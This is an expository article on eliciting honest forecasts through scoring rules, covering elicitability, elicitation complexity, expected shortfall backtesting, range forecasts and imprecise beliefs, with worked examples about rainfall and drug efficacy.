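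The choice of payment also affects how much work the agent does. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), the principal wants the mean of an uncertain outcome from an agent who can make his forecast more precise at a cost. She can observe neither the cost nor the precision. Osband derived the contracts that minimise her combined payments and planning losses, and found that competition between agents tends to help her much more than letting them choose contracts according to their expertise.

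### When convex level sets are enough

Convex level sets guarantee that a payment exists if the feature changes smoothly enough with the belief. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham proved a theorem of this kind in 2008 for finitely many outcomes. Steinwart and colleagues extended it to beliefs with bounded probability densities over a much wider range of outcomes. They assume that the feature is continuous, meaning that beliefs giving nearly the same probability to every event have nearly the same feature value. They also assume that, except at the ends of the feature's range, some slight change to the belief raises the feature and another lowers it.

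The proof builds an identification function. For any value t, the beliefs whose feature value is below t form a convex set. If they did not, two beliefs could have values 1 and 2, say, while some mixture of them had value 3. The path from the belief with value 1 to that mixture would pass through a belief with value 2. The mixture would then lie between two beliefs with value 2, which is impossible if level sets are convex. The beliefs with values above t form a convex set for the same reason.

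A flat boundary can separate these two convex sets, and it consists of all beliefs under which some quantity V(t, x) has expected value zero. Integrating V over t, as in Osband's formula, gives the payment. Under the forecaster's belief, V has positive expected value when t is below the true answer and negative expected value when t is above it, so his expected payment falls as his report moves away from the truth in either direction.

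The integral makes sense only if the boundaries for different values of t fit together well enough. In a 2012 draft, Lambert gave an argument that they do, but it works with finitely many outcomes and fails with infinitely many. Steinwart and colleagues found the error, saw no simple way to repair it, and proved the result another way. Lambert replaced the draft in 2013.

The assumption that slight changes can always move the feature is mainly a convenience. For example, a feature might equal the mean up to 1 centimetre, stay at 1 while the mean goes from 1 to 2, and then rise again. This violates the assumption, but the farmer can still elicit the feature with a payment built from a convex curve that is straight between 1 and 2 and bends everywhere else. Continuity matters more, because a feature with only a few possible values usually jumps from one to another, and *Three Types of Calibration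 with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that convex level sets are then not sufficient.

### The mode

The best-known feature that has convex level sets but can't be asked for alone is the mode of a continuous quantity, the point where the probability density is highest. If two densities both peak at 1 centimetre, so does any mixture of them. But the mode doesn't change continuously with the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose his density peaks at 1 centimetre, and he then adds a narrow, taller spike at 5 centimetres with a total probability of 0.001. No event's probability changes by more than 0.001, yet the mode moves from 1 centimetre to 5.

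This also shows why no bounded payment can work. Before he added the spike, reporting 1 had to pay more in expectation than reporting 5. A spike with a small enough probability changes each expected payment by less than half the difference, so he would still prefer to report 1. But the honest answer is now 5, because a spike that is narrow enough is the highest point of the density however little probability it contains.

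Frongillo and Waggoner credit Heinrich (2014) with the proof that the mode is not elicitable. They also report a 2022 result that this remains true even when every permitted density has only one local peak. The farmer can get close to the mode with the stationmasters' first bonus, a fixed prize for a forecast within a set distance of the actual rainfall. Under suitable conditions, the forecaster's best report approaches the mode as she narrows that distance. However, his chance of winning falls towards zero, and so does his incentive to answer carefully. The mode is elicitable when there are finitely many outcomes, because a prize for naming the right outcome elicits the most likely one.

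### New features and several numbers at once

Recent work has applied the convexity test to more elaborate features. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) studies quantiles for which the required probability changes with the amount. Earlier authors had shown that their level sets are always convex if this probability falls as the amount rises, but may not be otherwise. The paper looks for conditions for convexity that are as close as possible to necessary and sufficient. *Generalized Orlicz premia* (2025) makes convex level sets one of the axioms that characterise a class of rules for pricing insurance. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) instead chooses a score first and defines the risk measure as the report that minimises the expected score.

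Navas extends Osband's principle to outcomes that consist of several shares adding up to one, such as the proportions of sand, silt and clay in a soil sample. Such outcomes can be averaged in several ways, depending on how the distance between them is measured. Many payments elicit the ordinary arithmetic mean, and many elicit a rescaled geometric mean. Another average, the Fréchet mean, minimises the expected squared distance, measured along the surface of a sphere after taking the square roots of the shares. With three or more shares, this squared distance is essentially the only smooth penalty that elicits the Fréchet mean. Navas proves that no smooth penalty elicits any of a range of averages between these cases, even though each has an identification function.

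This cannot happen with a single number, because multiplying an identification function by any positive weight then gives slopes that can be added up into a payment. With several numbers, the slopes in different directions must also be consistent, so that the payment for a report doesn't depend on the order in which they are added. For the Fréchet mean, only a constant weight makes them consistent. All the smooth payments that elicit it therefore rank any two forecasters the same way, and the disagreement over Ann and Bob cannot arise.

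## What must be asked in addition when a feature cannot be asked for alone?

A farmer can't ask for the variance of tomorrow's rainfall by itself, but she can compute it, like any other feature, from the forecaster's whole belief. With n possible amounts of rain, she would have to ask for n − 1 probabilities, so the question is how few numbers she can ask for and still compute the variance.

In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proposed a way to measure how much must be asked, and *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) generalised it. The elicitation complexity of a feature is the smallest k for which some payment elicits a report of k numbers from which the principal can compute the feature. She may have no other use for those numbers.

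### Two questions for the variance

The variance is the mean of the squared amount minus the square of the mean. Take again the forecaster who gives probability 0.4 to no rain, 0.3 to 1 centimetre, 0.2 to 2 and 0.1 to 10. His mean is 1.7, his mean square is 11.1, and his variance is 11.1 − 1.7² = 8.21. The farmer can ask for the first two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and charge him

(r₁ − x)² + (r₂ − x²)².

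As when she adds up scores for separate events, he does best to give both numbers honestly.

If the farmer asks for the mean m and the variance v directly, and charges (m − x)² + (v − (x − m)²)², the forecaster can gain by lying about m. The second term compares v with (x − m)², whose average is the variance only when m is the true mean. By changing m, he can make (x − m)² easier to predict. If he says 5, a dry day and a flood of 10 centimetres are equally far from his stated mean, so the flood no longer causes an enormous error. The farmer can still let him answer in means and variances if she first converts his answer into the mean square it implies, v + m², and then uses the first formula. The table shows the penalties he expects.

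| Reported mean and variance | Tempting penalty | Penalty after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 and 8.21 (honest) | 418.8 | 888.5 |
| 5 and 19.1 | 59.8 | 1,988.4 |

### Why one number is not enough

A feature can fail the convexity test and still require asking for only one number. The square of the mean fails because a forecaster who is sure of −1 degree tomorrow and one who is sure of +1 degree both have a squared mean of 1, while an even mixture of their beliefs has a squared mean of 0. But the farmer can ask for the mean and square it herself. So the fact that the variance fails the test doesn't yet prove that it takes two numbers.

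Without a further condition, one number would always be enough. The forecaster could write his mean as 01.70 and his mean square as 11.10, then alternate their digits to get 0111.7100, or 111.71. The farmer could separate the digits and charge the same penalty as before. Frongillo and Kash point out that a single real number can encode an entire belief in a similar way, even when the outcome can be any real number, so every feature would have a complexity of one and the measure would be useless.

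Frongillo and Kash therefore count only identifiable reports. A report of k numbers must come with k identification functions, which give k equations that all hold if and only if the report is honest. The answer 111.71 is honest only for beliefs with a mean of 1.7 and a mean square of 11.1. Checking this takes two equations, but a single number is allowed only one. Frongillo and Kash argue that the restriction is weak because the slopes of a smooth payment normally supply such equations.

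Suppose a single identifiable number s determined the variance. If two beliefs share a value of s, so does every mixture of them, and all these mixtures must have the same variance. But the variance of an even mixture is the average of the two beliefs' variances plus a quarter of the squared gap between their means. The two means must therefore be equal, so s also determines the mean. One equation describes all the beliefs that share a value of s, and one equation also describes all the beliefs with a given mean. Since the first set lies within the second, the two sets must be the same. But beliefs with the same mean can have different variances, which contradicts the assumption.

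The first half of this proof doesn't use the restriction. If honest answers about one observation let the farmer compute the variance, they also let her compute the mean, whatever questions she asked.

### The lowest expected penalty

The variance belongs to a large family of features for which Frongillo and Kash found exactly how much must be asked. Even a forecaster who gives his best report expects some penalty, because he can't be sure of the outcome. Statisticians call this lowest expected penalty the Bayes risk. When the penalty is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, the best report is the mean and the Bayes risk is the variance, which is 8.21 for the rainfall belief.

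Suppose a penalty L elicits some feature. The farmer can ask for that feature, a, and also for the penalty r that the forecaster expects a to bring him. She then charges

H(r) + h(r)(L(a, x) − r),

where h is positive and falls as r rises, and H is a curve whose slope at r is h(r). This is the tangent construction again, turned upside down. The formula gives the height of the line that touches H at r, measured at the penalty L(a, x). Since H bends downwards, its tangents lie above it everywhere except where they touch. The forecaster is therefore best off naming the penalty he really expects, and his expected charge is then H at that penalty. As H is rising, he also wants that penalty to be as low as possible, so he reports a honestly.

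If h(r) = 1/(1 + r), for example, then H(r) = ln(1 + r). The forecaster expects a charge of 2.22 if he honestly reports a mean of 1.7 and a variance of 8.21, and a charge of 3.00 if he instead reports 5 and 19.1.

If eliciting a feature takes k numbers, this construction shows that eliciting its Bayes risk takes at most k + 1, as long as the combined report is of a permitted kind. Frongillo and Kash also prove that it takes at least k. When two beliefs have different optimal reports, no single report is optimal for both, so the lowest expected penalty under a mixture of them is higher than the average of their separate minimums. As with the variance and the mean, a payment that reveals the Bayes risk must therefore reveal the feature too. If the feature already determines the Bayes risk, k numbers are enough. For instance, the penalty r² − 2rx elicits the mean, and its lowest expected value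 is minus the squared mean. Otherwise, for a rich enough set of beliefs, it takes k + 1.

Outside this family, an extra question may not help even if it looks like the right one. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first answer is the probability c of outcome 3, and the second is the probability of outcome 1 plus c times the probability of outcome 2. Frongillo and Kash cite a proof that no twice-differentiable payment elicits the two together, even though the second answer would be an ordinary expected value, and easy to elicit, if the principal knew c.

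### Features that need many numbers

Some features that sound equally modest require very different numbers of answers. The farmer can learn the highest probability the forecaster gives to any amount by asking for two things, the most likely amount and its probability. Frongillo and Kash slightly widen their class of reports to allow the first answer. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham required each reported number to be elicitable by itself, and under that rule the same feature needs n − 1 numbers, as many as reporting the whole belief.

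Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is the lowest expected penalty under the logarithmic score. That score elicits the whole belief, so the farmer must ask for the whole belief to learn the entropy. This takes n − 1 numbers when there are n outcomes, and infinitely many for a continuous quantity. The sum of the squared probabilities requires just as many.

The newest bound concerns the central moments, the averages of (x − mean)ⁿ, of which the variance is the case n = 2. The farmer can compute the nth central moment from n numbers, the means of x, x² and so on up to xⁿ. In 2015 Frongillo and Kash conjectured that no identifiable report with fewer numbers would be enough. *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (Jia, 2026) offers a proof, which also covers skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that needs three numbers, and kurtosis, which reflects how much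 weight lies in the extremes and needs four. The bound is surprising because two equations are enough to determine a mean and a fourth central moment, yet no payment based on one observation can elicit them through an identifiable report of only two or three numbers. For smooth penalties with smoothly varying reports, Jia proves the same bound without the identifiability condition. The paper is a preprint whose argument was partly developed with OpenAI's Codex. Jia reviewed the proofs, but other mathematicians should check them before anyone relies on the result.

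Frongillo and Waggoner report that the mode of a continuous quantity has infinite complexity. The midpoint of the most likely interval of a fixed width also has infinite complexity, although the farmer can elicit it with one question and a fixed prize for coming close enough. The restriction to identifiable reports evidently excludes some questions that a principal could use. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) studies a different restriction, under which a small change in belief can change the reported numbers only by a proportionally small amount.

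A second observation can replace a second question. If x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from the forecaster's belief, the expected value of (x₁ − x₂)²/2 is the variance, so the farmer can ask for the variance alone and reduce the payment by the squared distance between the answer and that quantity. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) studies this tradeoff between the number of answers and the number of observations. A second observation can sometimes replace many questions. For example, the sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent draws coincide, so with two draws the farmer can ask for that number alone. But the forecaster must believe the draws are independent. If he is unsure whether a wet spell has begun, he will expect the two days to be similar, and the variance he is paid to report will leave out his uncertainty about the spell.

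### Expected shortfall and the testing of banks

Expected shortfall, the average loss in a bank's worst cases, is also a Bayes risk. For the worst 10% of cases, let x be the loss and charge the bank

z + 10 × max(x − z, 0)

for a report z. This is the pinball loss multiplied by ten, plus the loss x itself, which the report can't affect. The bank's best z is therefore its value-at-risk, the loss that it has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the lowest expected charge is its expected shortfall. The construction for Bayes risks then gives a payment that elicits both numbers. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found such payments first, in work published in 2016, and their formula gave Frongillo and Kash the idea for the general one.

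Asking for the second number removes the earlier obstacle. The bank that is certain to lose 5 million reports a value-at-risk of 5 and a shortfall of 5. The bank that gives a 10 million loss probability 0.05 reports 0 and 5. A bank with an even mixture of their beliefs reports 5 and 6.25. Since the first two banks no longer give the same answer, the third need not agree with them. Fissler and Ziegel also showed that k + 1 numbers are enough for a weighted average of shortfalls at k different levels, and Frongillo and Kash proved that k + 1 is the minimum.

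This mattered for backtesting, in which a regulator compares a bank's past risk forecasts with its actual gains and losses. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argued that expected shortfall had no score, so regulators could not backtest it by comparing scores. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) had already suggested a way around this, which was to estimate the value-at-risk first and then treat it as fixed, so that the shortfall becomes an ordinary mean of the losses beyond it. A joint score lets the regulator do both steps at once.

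Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) also narrowed the dispute in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. A traditional backtest checks whether a bank's figures are correct, which does not require the measure to be elicitable. Elicitability matters when the regulator wants to know which of two methods is better. The paper proposes comparing each bank's average joint score with that of a standard method. The regulator can pass the bank unless its model is significantly worse, or reverse the burden of proof and pass it only if its model is significantly better.

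A simulation ran 250 trading days 10,000 times. One method used each day's expected return and the other used only the long-run distribution. When the bank had the better method, it clearly passed the traditional and comparative tests about equally often, in 87% to 94% of runs. When the regulator's standard method was better, the bank's cruder model still passed the traditional tests because its figures were correct given the little information it used. The comparative tests were much better at detecting that it was the worse model.

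*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that the joint score compares value-at-risk and shortfall estimates only as a pair, so a bank with the better shortfall estimate can lose because its value-at-risk estimate was poor. Fissler and colleagues add that many joint scores are valid and that regulators would have to choose one. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) avoids the joint score by testing value-at-risk at several levels, which implicitly tests the shortfall. Even with a joint score, a bank still has an incentive to report low risk if doing so lets it hold less capital.

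### What the extra questions cost

Every additional question takes the forecaster some effort, and it can also weaken his incentives. Suppose rainfall can't exceed 10 centimetres and the farmer must keep the total payment between 0 and 1. If she asks only for the mean, she can pay 1 − (r − x)²/100, and an error of 0.5 centimetres lowers the forecaster's expected payment by 0.0025. If she also asks for the mean square and gives each question half the budget, the same error lowers it by only 0.00125. Squared rainfall can be as high as 100, so she has to divide the second penalty by 10,000, and an error of 2 in the mean square lowers his expected payment by only 0.0002. Either error would change her estimate of the variance by about 2. She could instead pick one question at random and use the whole budget for it, but his expected losses would be the same.

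Elicitation complexity counts the numbers a forecaster must report, which is a rough guide to how much he reveals. Reporting the mean and the mean square reveals only the mean and variance of his belief, but if he minds disclosing the mean, no rewording of the questions will help. For entropy, he has to disclose his entire belief. Nobody seems to have worked out a comparable count of the least extra disclosure needed for preferences.

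## When can a category or a range be reported honestly?

A farmer deciding whether to cover her crops may only need to know which kind of weather is most likely, or whether the chance of rain is above 60%, rather than an exact probability. Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied multiple-choice questions like these, in which the forecaster picks exactly one answer from a short list.

Suppose tomorrow will be dry, drizzly or stormy. A fixed prize for naming the weather that occurs elicits the most likely weather, but no payment elicits the second most likely if the farmer asks only for that. Suppose one forecaster gives dry, drizzle and storm probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both should answer "drizzle". But an even mixture of their beliefs is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which makes drizzle the most likely. The beliefs that share the answer "drizzle" therefore don't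 form a convex set, as they would have to for a payment to work.

She can get the answer by asking for a full ranking. She pays $2 if the forecaster ranked the actual weather first, $1 if he ranked it second and nothing if he ranked it last. The first forecaster expects $1.40 from an honest ranking and $1.30 if he swaps dry and drizzle. Putting a less likely outcome above a more likely one always lowers his expected payment.

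The question "Is your probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.6, yes or no?" fails for the same reason. Forecasters with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 should both say no, but the average of their beliefs is 0.5, for which the answer is yes. The question works if the possible answers are "below", "between" and "above". The farmer can pay $1 for "below" if it stays dry, $1 for "above" if it rains, and 60 cents for "between" whatever happens. A forecaster with belief p expects 1 − p dollars from "below", p dollars from "above" and 0.6 dollars from "between", so "between" is his best answer exactly when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

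### Power diagrams

Multiple-choice questions can fail to elicit honest answers even when the beliefs behind each answer form a convex group. Suppose the farmer asks whether rain is more likely than not on Saturday, and asks the same about Sunday only if the forecaster says no. The possible answers are "Saturday wet", "Saturday dry, Sunday wet" and "both dry". Each group is convex because any mixture of two beliefs with the same answer also has that answer.

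A forecaster with a strong view about Sunday may lie about Saturday in order to be asked about Sunday. Suppose the farmer pays $1 for each correct call, and the forecaster gives Saturday a 0.55 chance of rain and Sunday 0.9. He expects $0.55 if he honestly says that Saturday will be wet, but $0.45 + $0.90 = $1.35 if he says it will be dry and then predicts a wet Sunday. Paying an extra 90 cents to everyone who says "Saturday wet" would keep him honest, but a forecaster who gives both days a 0.45 chance of rain would then gain by lying. He would expect $1.35 from "Saturday wet" and only $1.10 from the truth.

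No other payment does better. A forecaster who gives Saturday a 0.5 chance of rain must expect the same payment from "Saturday wet" as from whichever other answer fits his view of Sunday. Expected payments change linearly with his belief, so two answers that pay the same on part of a flat boundary pay the same all along it. All three answers must therefore pay the same when Saturday's chance is 0.5, whatever he thinks about Sunday. The two answers that predict a dry Saturday must also pay the same whenever Sunday's chance is 0.5. A linear difference that is zero on two crossing boundaries is zero everywhere, so those two answers would always pay the same and he would have no reason to be honest about Sunday. To avoid this, the farmer has to ask everyone about Sunday, including forecasters who expect a wet Saturday.

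Lambert and Shoham found the exact condition under which payments that elicit honest answers exist. In an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, Lambert states that, with finitely many outcomes and answers, such payments exist if and only if the answers divide the beliefs into a power diagram.

Frongillo and Witkowski describe a power diagram as a type of weighted Voronoi diagram. An ordinary Voronoi diagram can be pictured as a map that assigns every house to its nearest post office, with straight boundaries halfway between neighbouring offices. In a power diagram, each office also has a weight, which is subtracted from the squared distance between house and office before the offices are compared. A larger weight gives an office a larger territory, but the boundaries stay straight. In the weekend question, the boundary between the two dry-Saturday answers would run into the middle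 of another straight boundary, which can't happen in a power diagram.

To turn the map into payments, let each point be a belief p, and give each answer a site s and a weight w. The weighted squared distance from p to s is

|p|² − 2p·s + |s|² − w,

where p·s means multiplying the matching entries of p and s and adding up the results. The term |p|² is the same for every answer. The answer with the smallest weighted distance is therefore the one with the largest 2p·s − |s|² + w, which is the forecaster's expected payment if the farmer pays 2sᵢ − |s|² + w when outcome i occurs. The same steps in reverse turn any set of payments into sites and weights, which is why the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

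For the question with three ranges, the map is just the line from 0 to 1. Suppose the farmer puts the sites in the middle of the ranges, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Without weights, the boundaries fall at 0.35 and 0.65, so a forecaster with belief 0.38 would wrongly say "between". To move them to 0.4 and 0.6, she gives each site a weight equal to the square of half its range's width, which is 0.04 for the outer ranges and 0.01 for the middle one. If m is the middle of the reported range and h is half its width, she pays

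1 − (m − x)² + h².

| Answer | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 − 0.6p |
| Between | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Above 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.4 + 0.6p |

These are the earlier payments multiplied by 0.6, with 40 cents added to each.

### Ranges of probabilities

Weather services often forecast a range, such as a 10–20% chance of rain. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, derived the weighted rule above for such ranges. They also proved that applying the quadratic score to the middle of each range, without the weights, rewards honesty only if all the ranges are equally wide.

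Their general result describes every payment that works for ranges of a single probability. Each boundary between two ranges is the price of a bet on rain. A forecaster who says "between" instead of "below" buys a bet at 40 cents on the dollar, and one who says "above" buys that bet and another at 60 cents. He expects to gain from exactly the bets priced below his probability of rain, so he does best to name the range that contains it. The farmer can choose the size of each bet, so if she covers her crops only when the chance of rain is above 60%, she can make the 60-cent bet the largest.

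Rounding is a special case of reporting a range. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest 10% and says 20% means 15–25%. The farmer can apply the ordinary quadratic score to the rounded figure, because the forecaster's expected score is best when he reports the figure nearest his belief, which is the honest one. She shouldn't use the middle of each range instead, because the end ranges, 0–5% and 95–100%, are only half as wide as the others.

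Mitchell and Ferro used real rain forecasts to estimate how much using the wrong score would matter. They treated exact probabilities from the British and Australian weather services as the forecasters' true beliefs, and worked out which range would earn the best expected score without the weights. In forecasts made 12 hours ahead, a forecaster who cared only about his score would have named the wrong range 5% of the time at Heathrow and 11.5% at Perth. With the British ranges, for example, someone who believed the probability was 19% would have said 20–25% instead of 10–20%.

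The errors at Perth were mostly near 0 and 1, where they made the forecasts too extreme. When Mitchell and Ferro applied the Australian ranges to Heathrow, the errors followed much the same pattern, so the choice of ranges matters as well as the weather. The forecasters' measured skill was almost the same under the wrong score as under the right one, so a weather service could easily miss the problem.

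### Ranges of amounts

A forecaster can also give a range for the rainfall itself, such as an interval that has at least an 80% chance of containing it. Usually many intervals qualify, so the farmer must decide whether she wants one of them or all of them. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2019), in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals*, call the first a selective report and the second an exhaustive report. They prove that, under mild conditions, at most one of the two kinds has a payment that rewards honest reporting.

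The median, which the plain distance elicits, allows only selective reports. If a forecaster gives 0 and 1 centimetre a 50% chance each, every amount from 0 to 1 is a median. If he leans even slightly towards 0, the only median is 0. A payment for the complete set would have to make "everything from 0 to 1" strictly better at exactly 50%, and "only 0" strictly better as soon as he leaned towards 0. No payment can do both, because expected payments change continuously with his probabilities. The farmer can't elicit the lowest median either, because the honest answer would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the forecaster leaned towards 1.

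No payment can reliably elicit a single 80% interval, but Fissler and colleagues show that one can elicit the complete collection. An interval that covers every possible amount of rainfall is correct for every forecaster, so any narrower interval would have to give him the same expected payment whenever he thinks it at least 80% likely to contain the rainfall, and a lower one whenever he doesn't. The difference between the two expected payments is linear in his probabilities, so it can't stay at zero above 80% and then fall below it. To elicit the complete collection, the farmer could, for example, draw an interval at random after the report and, if it is on the forecaster's list, sell him a bet for 80 cents that pays $1 if the rainfall lands inside it. The forecaster would want to list the intervals to which he gives more than 80%.

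Writing out such a list is impractical, so in practice a principal specifies which interval she wants. If she fixes the lower end at zero, the upper end is a quantile. If she fixes the midpoint at 2 centimetres, the forecaster reports a quantile of the distance from 2. Both intervals can be elicited. The shortest 80% interval, perhaps the most natural choice, can't be elicited in either sense.

Another common choice is the interval that leaves a 10% chance on each side, so its ends are the 10% and 90% quantiles. The farmer can charge the forecaster the width of his interval plus ten times the distance by which the rainfall misses it. This charge is ten times the sum of the pinball losses for the two quantiles. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions for the US Centers for Disease Control, used this score at several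 levels of probability. By November 2021, the Hub was building its combined forecast from the ten models with the best average score over the previous 12 weeks.

### Forecasters without an exact probability

Mitchell and Ferro assume that the forecaster can calculate an exact probability and only reports it coarsely. But if his data are poor or his models give different answers, he may be able to say only that the chance of rain is between 50% and 70%. Such a belief is called imprecise, and 50% and 70% are its lower and upper probabilities.

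This forecaster may not know which report pays best. Under the quadratic score, reporting 0.5 pays 0.75 whether or not it rains. Reporting 0.7 has an expected payment of 0.71 if the chance of rain is 0.5 and 0.79 if the chance is 0.7, so neither report is better across his whole range.

Letting the forecaster report the range itself doesn't solve the problem. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012, as Konek recounts, that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, requiring an honest report to pay at least as much as any other under every probability in the forecaster's range, and more under at least one.

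This is impossible for rain. If a forecaster has no idea whether it will rain, his honest report is "0 to 100%", so that report's expected payment must be at least as high as any other's, whatever the probability of rain. But when the probability is between 50% and 70%, the expected payment for "50 to 70%" must be at least as high as for "0 to 100%", so the two are equal there. Expected payment is a straight line when plotted against the probability of rain, and two straight lines that coincide between 50% and 70% coincide everywhere. The two reports therefore pay the same whether or not it rains, and so does every other range.

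Konek aims for something weaker than strict propriety. He represents an imprecise belief by the bets the forecaster would accept, and penalises both accepting a bet that loses and failing to accept one that wins. A forecaster with a range of 50–70% would neither buy nor sell a $1 bet on rain at 60 cents. He avoids the first error but is certain to make the second, since either buying or selling would have won. If losses count for more than missed gains, declining both sides can still score better than choosing one.

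Konek wants to find, for any consistent set of acceptable bets, a rule under which no other set has a lower penalty in every outcome. The rule should protect only consistent sets in this way. He says the paper makes only partial progress. Even complete success would leave the farmer with a problem, because the rule may have to fit the forecaster's particular range, which is what the farmer wants to find out.

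Another approach is to keep an ordinary strictly proper rule and ask the forecaster for every number he would be willing to report. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, show that what the farmer learns depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Suppose two experts put the chance of rain at 0.2 and 0.6, and the forecaster can't choose between them. If he accepts any report that is best according to at least one expert, he names 0.2 and 0.6. If he rejects a report only when both experts would prefer the same alternative, he accepts everything from 0.2 to 0.6. If he wants the best worst-case expectation under the quadratic score, he reports only 0.5, which is neither expert's estimate.

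The difference between the first two ways of deciding can matter because filling in the gap may add beliefs that nobody holds. Schervish and colleagues describe two experts who agree that two events are independent but disagree about how likely each is. Under an even mixture of their beliefs, one event makes the other more likely. The first way preserves the experts' agreement, but the score applies to a single forecast, so it doesn't reward the forecaster for listing the others.

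Singh and colleagues propose that the principal tell the forecaster how she will turn a range into a decision, and pay him a share of what the decision earns. Announcing one fixed method isn't enough to make honesty strictly his best choice. If the farmer always acts on the middle of the range, for example, "50 to 70%" and "exactly 60%" lead to the same decision and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that the problem remains under any other fixed method that never picks one decision when another is better under every probability in the range.

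Singh and colleagues therefore make the method random. After the report, the farmer draws a weight between 0 and 1 and acts on the point that far along the range, so a weight of 0.25 turns "50 to 70%" into 0.55. The forecaster knows how she will draw the weight but not what it will be. They assume that he evaluates each possible draw by applying the same weight to his own range. If the payment follows the quadratic score and every weight is equally likely, reporting "exactly 60%" instead of the honest range costs him 0.0033 on average, because the farmer would act on 0.6 when he would want her to act on some other number. This works only if the farmer has enough options that different beliefs lead to different decisions. If she can only cover her crops or leave them uncovered, many ranges will lead to the same payments.

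The assumption about the forecaster matters even more. Suppose his best guess is 0.6, whatever weight the farmer draws. If he reports "exactly 60%", she always acts on that guess, while the honest range makes her act on numbers he thinks are wrong and costs him the same 0.0033. He would therefore claim more precision than he has, and the farmer couldn't tell.

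## What can be learned when only indirect evidence can be checked?

The drug regulator will never see the fraction of patients the drug helps, and she can base her payments only on a few patients of her own. Azrieli and colleagues work out what a principal in this position can learn if she lets the agent report his whole belief.

The parameter, θ, is the unknown fraction of patients the drug helps. The regulator's data come from an experiment, which here means a rule giving the probability of each outcome for each value of θ. If she treats one patient, the drug helps with probability θ and fails to help with probability 1 − θ. Both sides know this rule.

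A belief about θ implies a belief about the outcome. If the company thinks the rate is either 20% or 60%, with equal probability, it must think a random patient has a 40% chance of benefiting. Azrieli and colleagues prove the regulator can elicit only this implied belief about outcomes and anything she can compute from it.

The proof has two parts. First, the company's belief about θ affects its expected payment only through the outcome probabilities it implies, so no payment can distinguish two companies that agree on those probabilities. Second, the regulator can elicit those probabilities by scoring the company's report of them with a strictly proper rule. If there are too many outcomes to list, she draws an event at random from a list of events whose probabilities determine the distribution, as the farmer did for her endless list of events.

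Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) had already proved the first half in *Elicitation for Aggregation*. It also matters in machine learning, where some methods train a system to give a distribution over possible probabilities, to separate randomness in the outcome from a lack of data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, conclude that no score based on single outcomes seems to reward honesty about the lack of data.

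### A second patient

With two patients, the regulator can distinguish the company that is certain of a 50% rate from the one that thinks 0% and 100% are equally likely, which it could not do with one patient. The first company gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both patients benefiting. The second gives 0.5, because it thinks the drug helps either everyone or no one. The table adds two more companies and shows the probability that each gives to every patient benefiting.

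| Belief about the rate | One patient | Two patients | Three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0% or 100%, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% with probability 0.8, otherwise 90% | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.197 |
| 60% with probability 0.8, otherwise 10% | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.173 |

The regulator can ask for the chance that a given patient benefits and the chance that both patients do, and pay the quadratic score for each answer. The first answer is the company's mean for θ and the second is its mean for θ². As with rainfall, these two means give the variance of the company's belief about θ, which is 0 for the first company, 0.25 for the second and 0.04 for the other two.

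This works because the company's uncertainty about the rate links the two results. If the first patient benefits, a high rate becomes more plausible, and so does a benefit for the second patient. The covariance between the results, which measures how far they move together, equals the variance of the company's belief about θ. The regulator wants to measure this shared uncertainty. In the farmer's example, where two days of rain were used to elicit the variance of rainfall, the forecaster's uncertainty about a wet spell affected both days and distorted the answer.

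Azrieli and colleagues prove more generally that if one experiment elicits the agent's mean for one function of the parameter and a separate experiment elicits his mean for another, the two together elicit his mean for the product. With n patients, the regulator can therefore elicit the company's means for θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ. If the company's belief has a density without sudden jumps or very steep slopes, the regulator can use these means to approximate it, with a squared error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

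The incentive to answer later questions honestly can be weak. The honest answers of the last two companies in the table first differ at the third question, about three patients, and only by 0.024. If either company gave the other's answer to that question, its expected quadratic score would fall by 0.024², or about 0.0006. The regulator would have to multiply the score by about 1.7 million to make that lie cost $1,000 in expectation.

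### Finding out how much the agent knows

With two observations, the principal can also learn whether the agent claims to know the parameter exactly. If the probability the company assigns to two benefits is the square of the probability it assigns to one, the variance of its belief about the rate is zero, so it is certain of the rate. Azrieli and colleagues extend this test to any experiment in which different parameter values lead to different outcome distributions. The principal elicits the agent's mean and variance for the probability of each event on a suitable list. If all the variances are zero, the agent is certain, and the principal can identify the parameter value he believes in from the means. He may still be wrong, since the payments reward him for reporting his belief whether or not it is correct.

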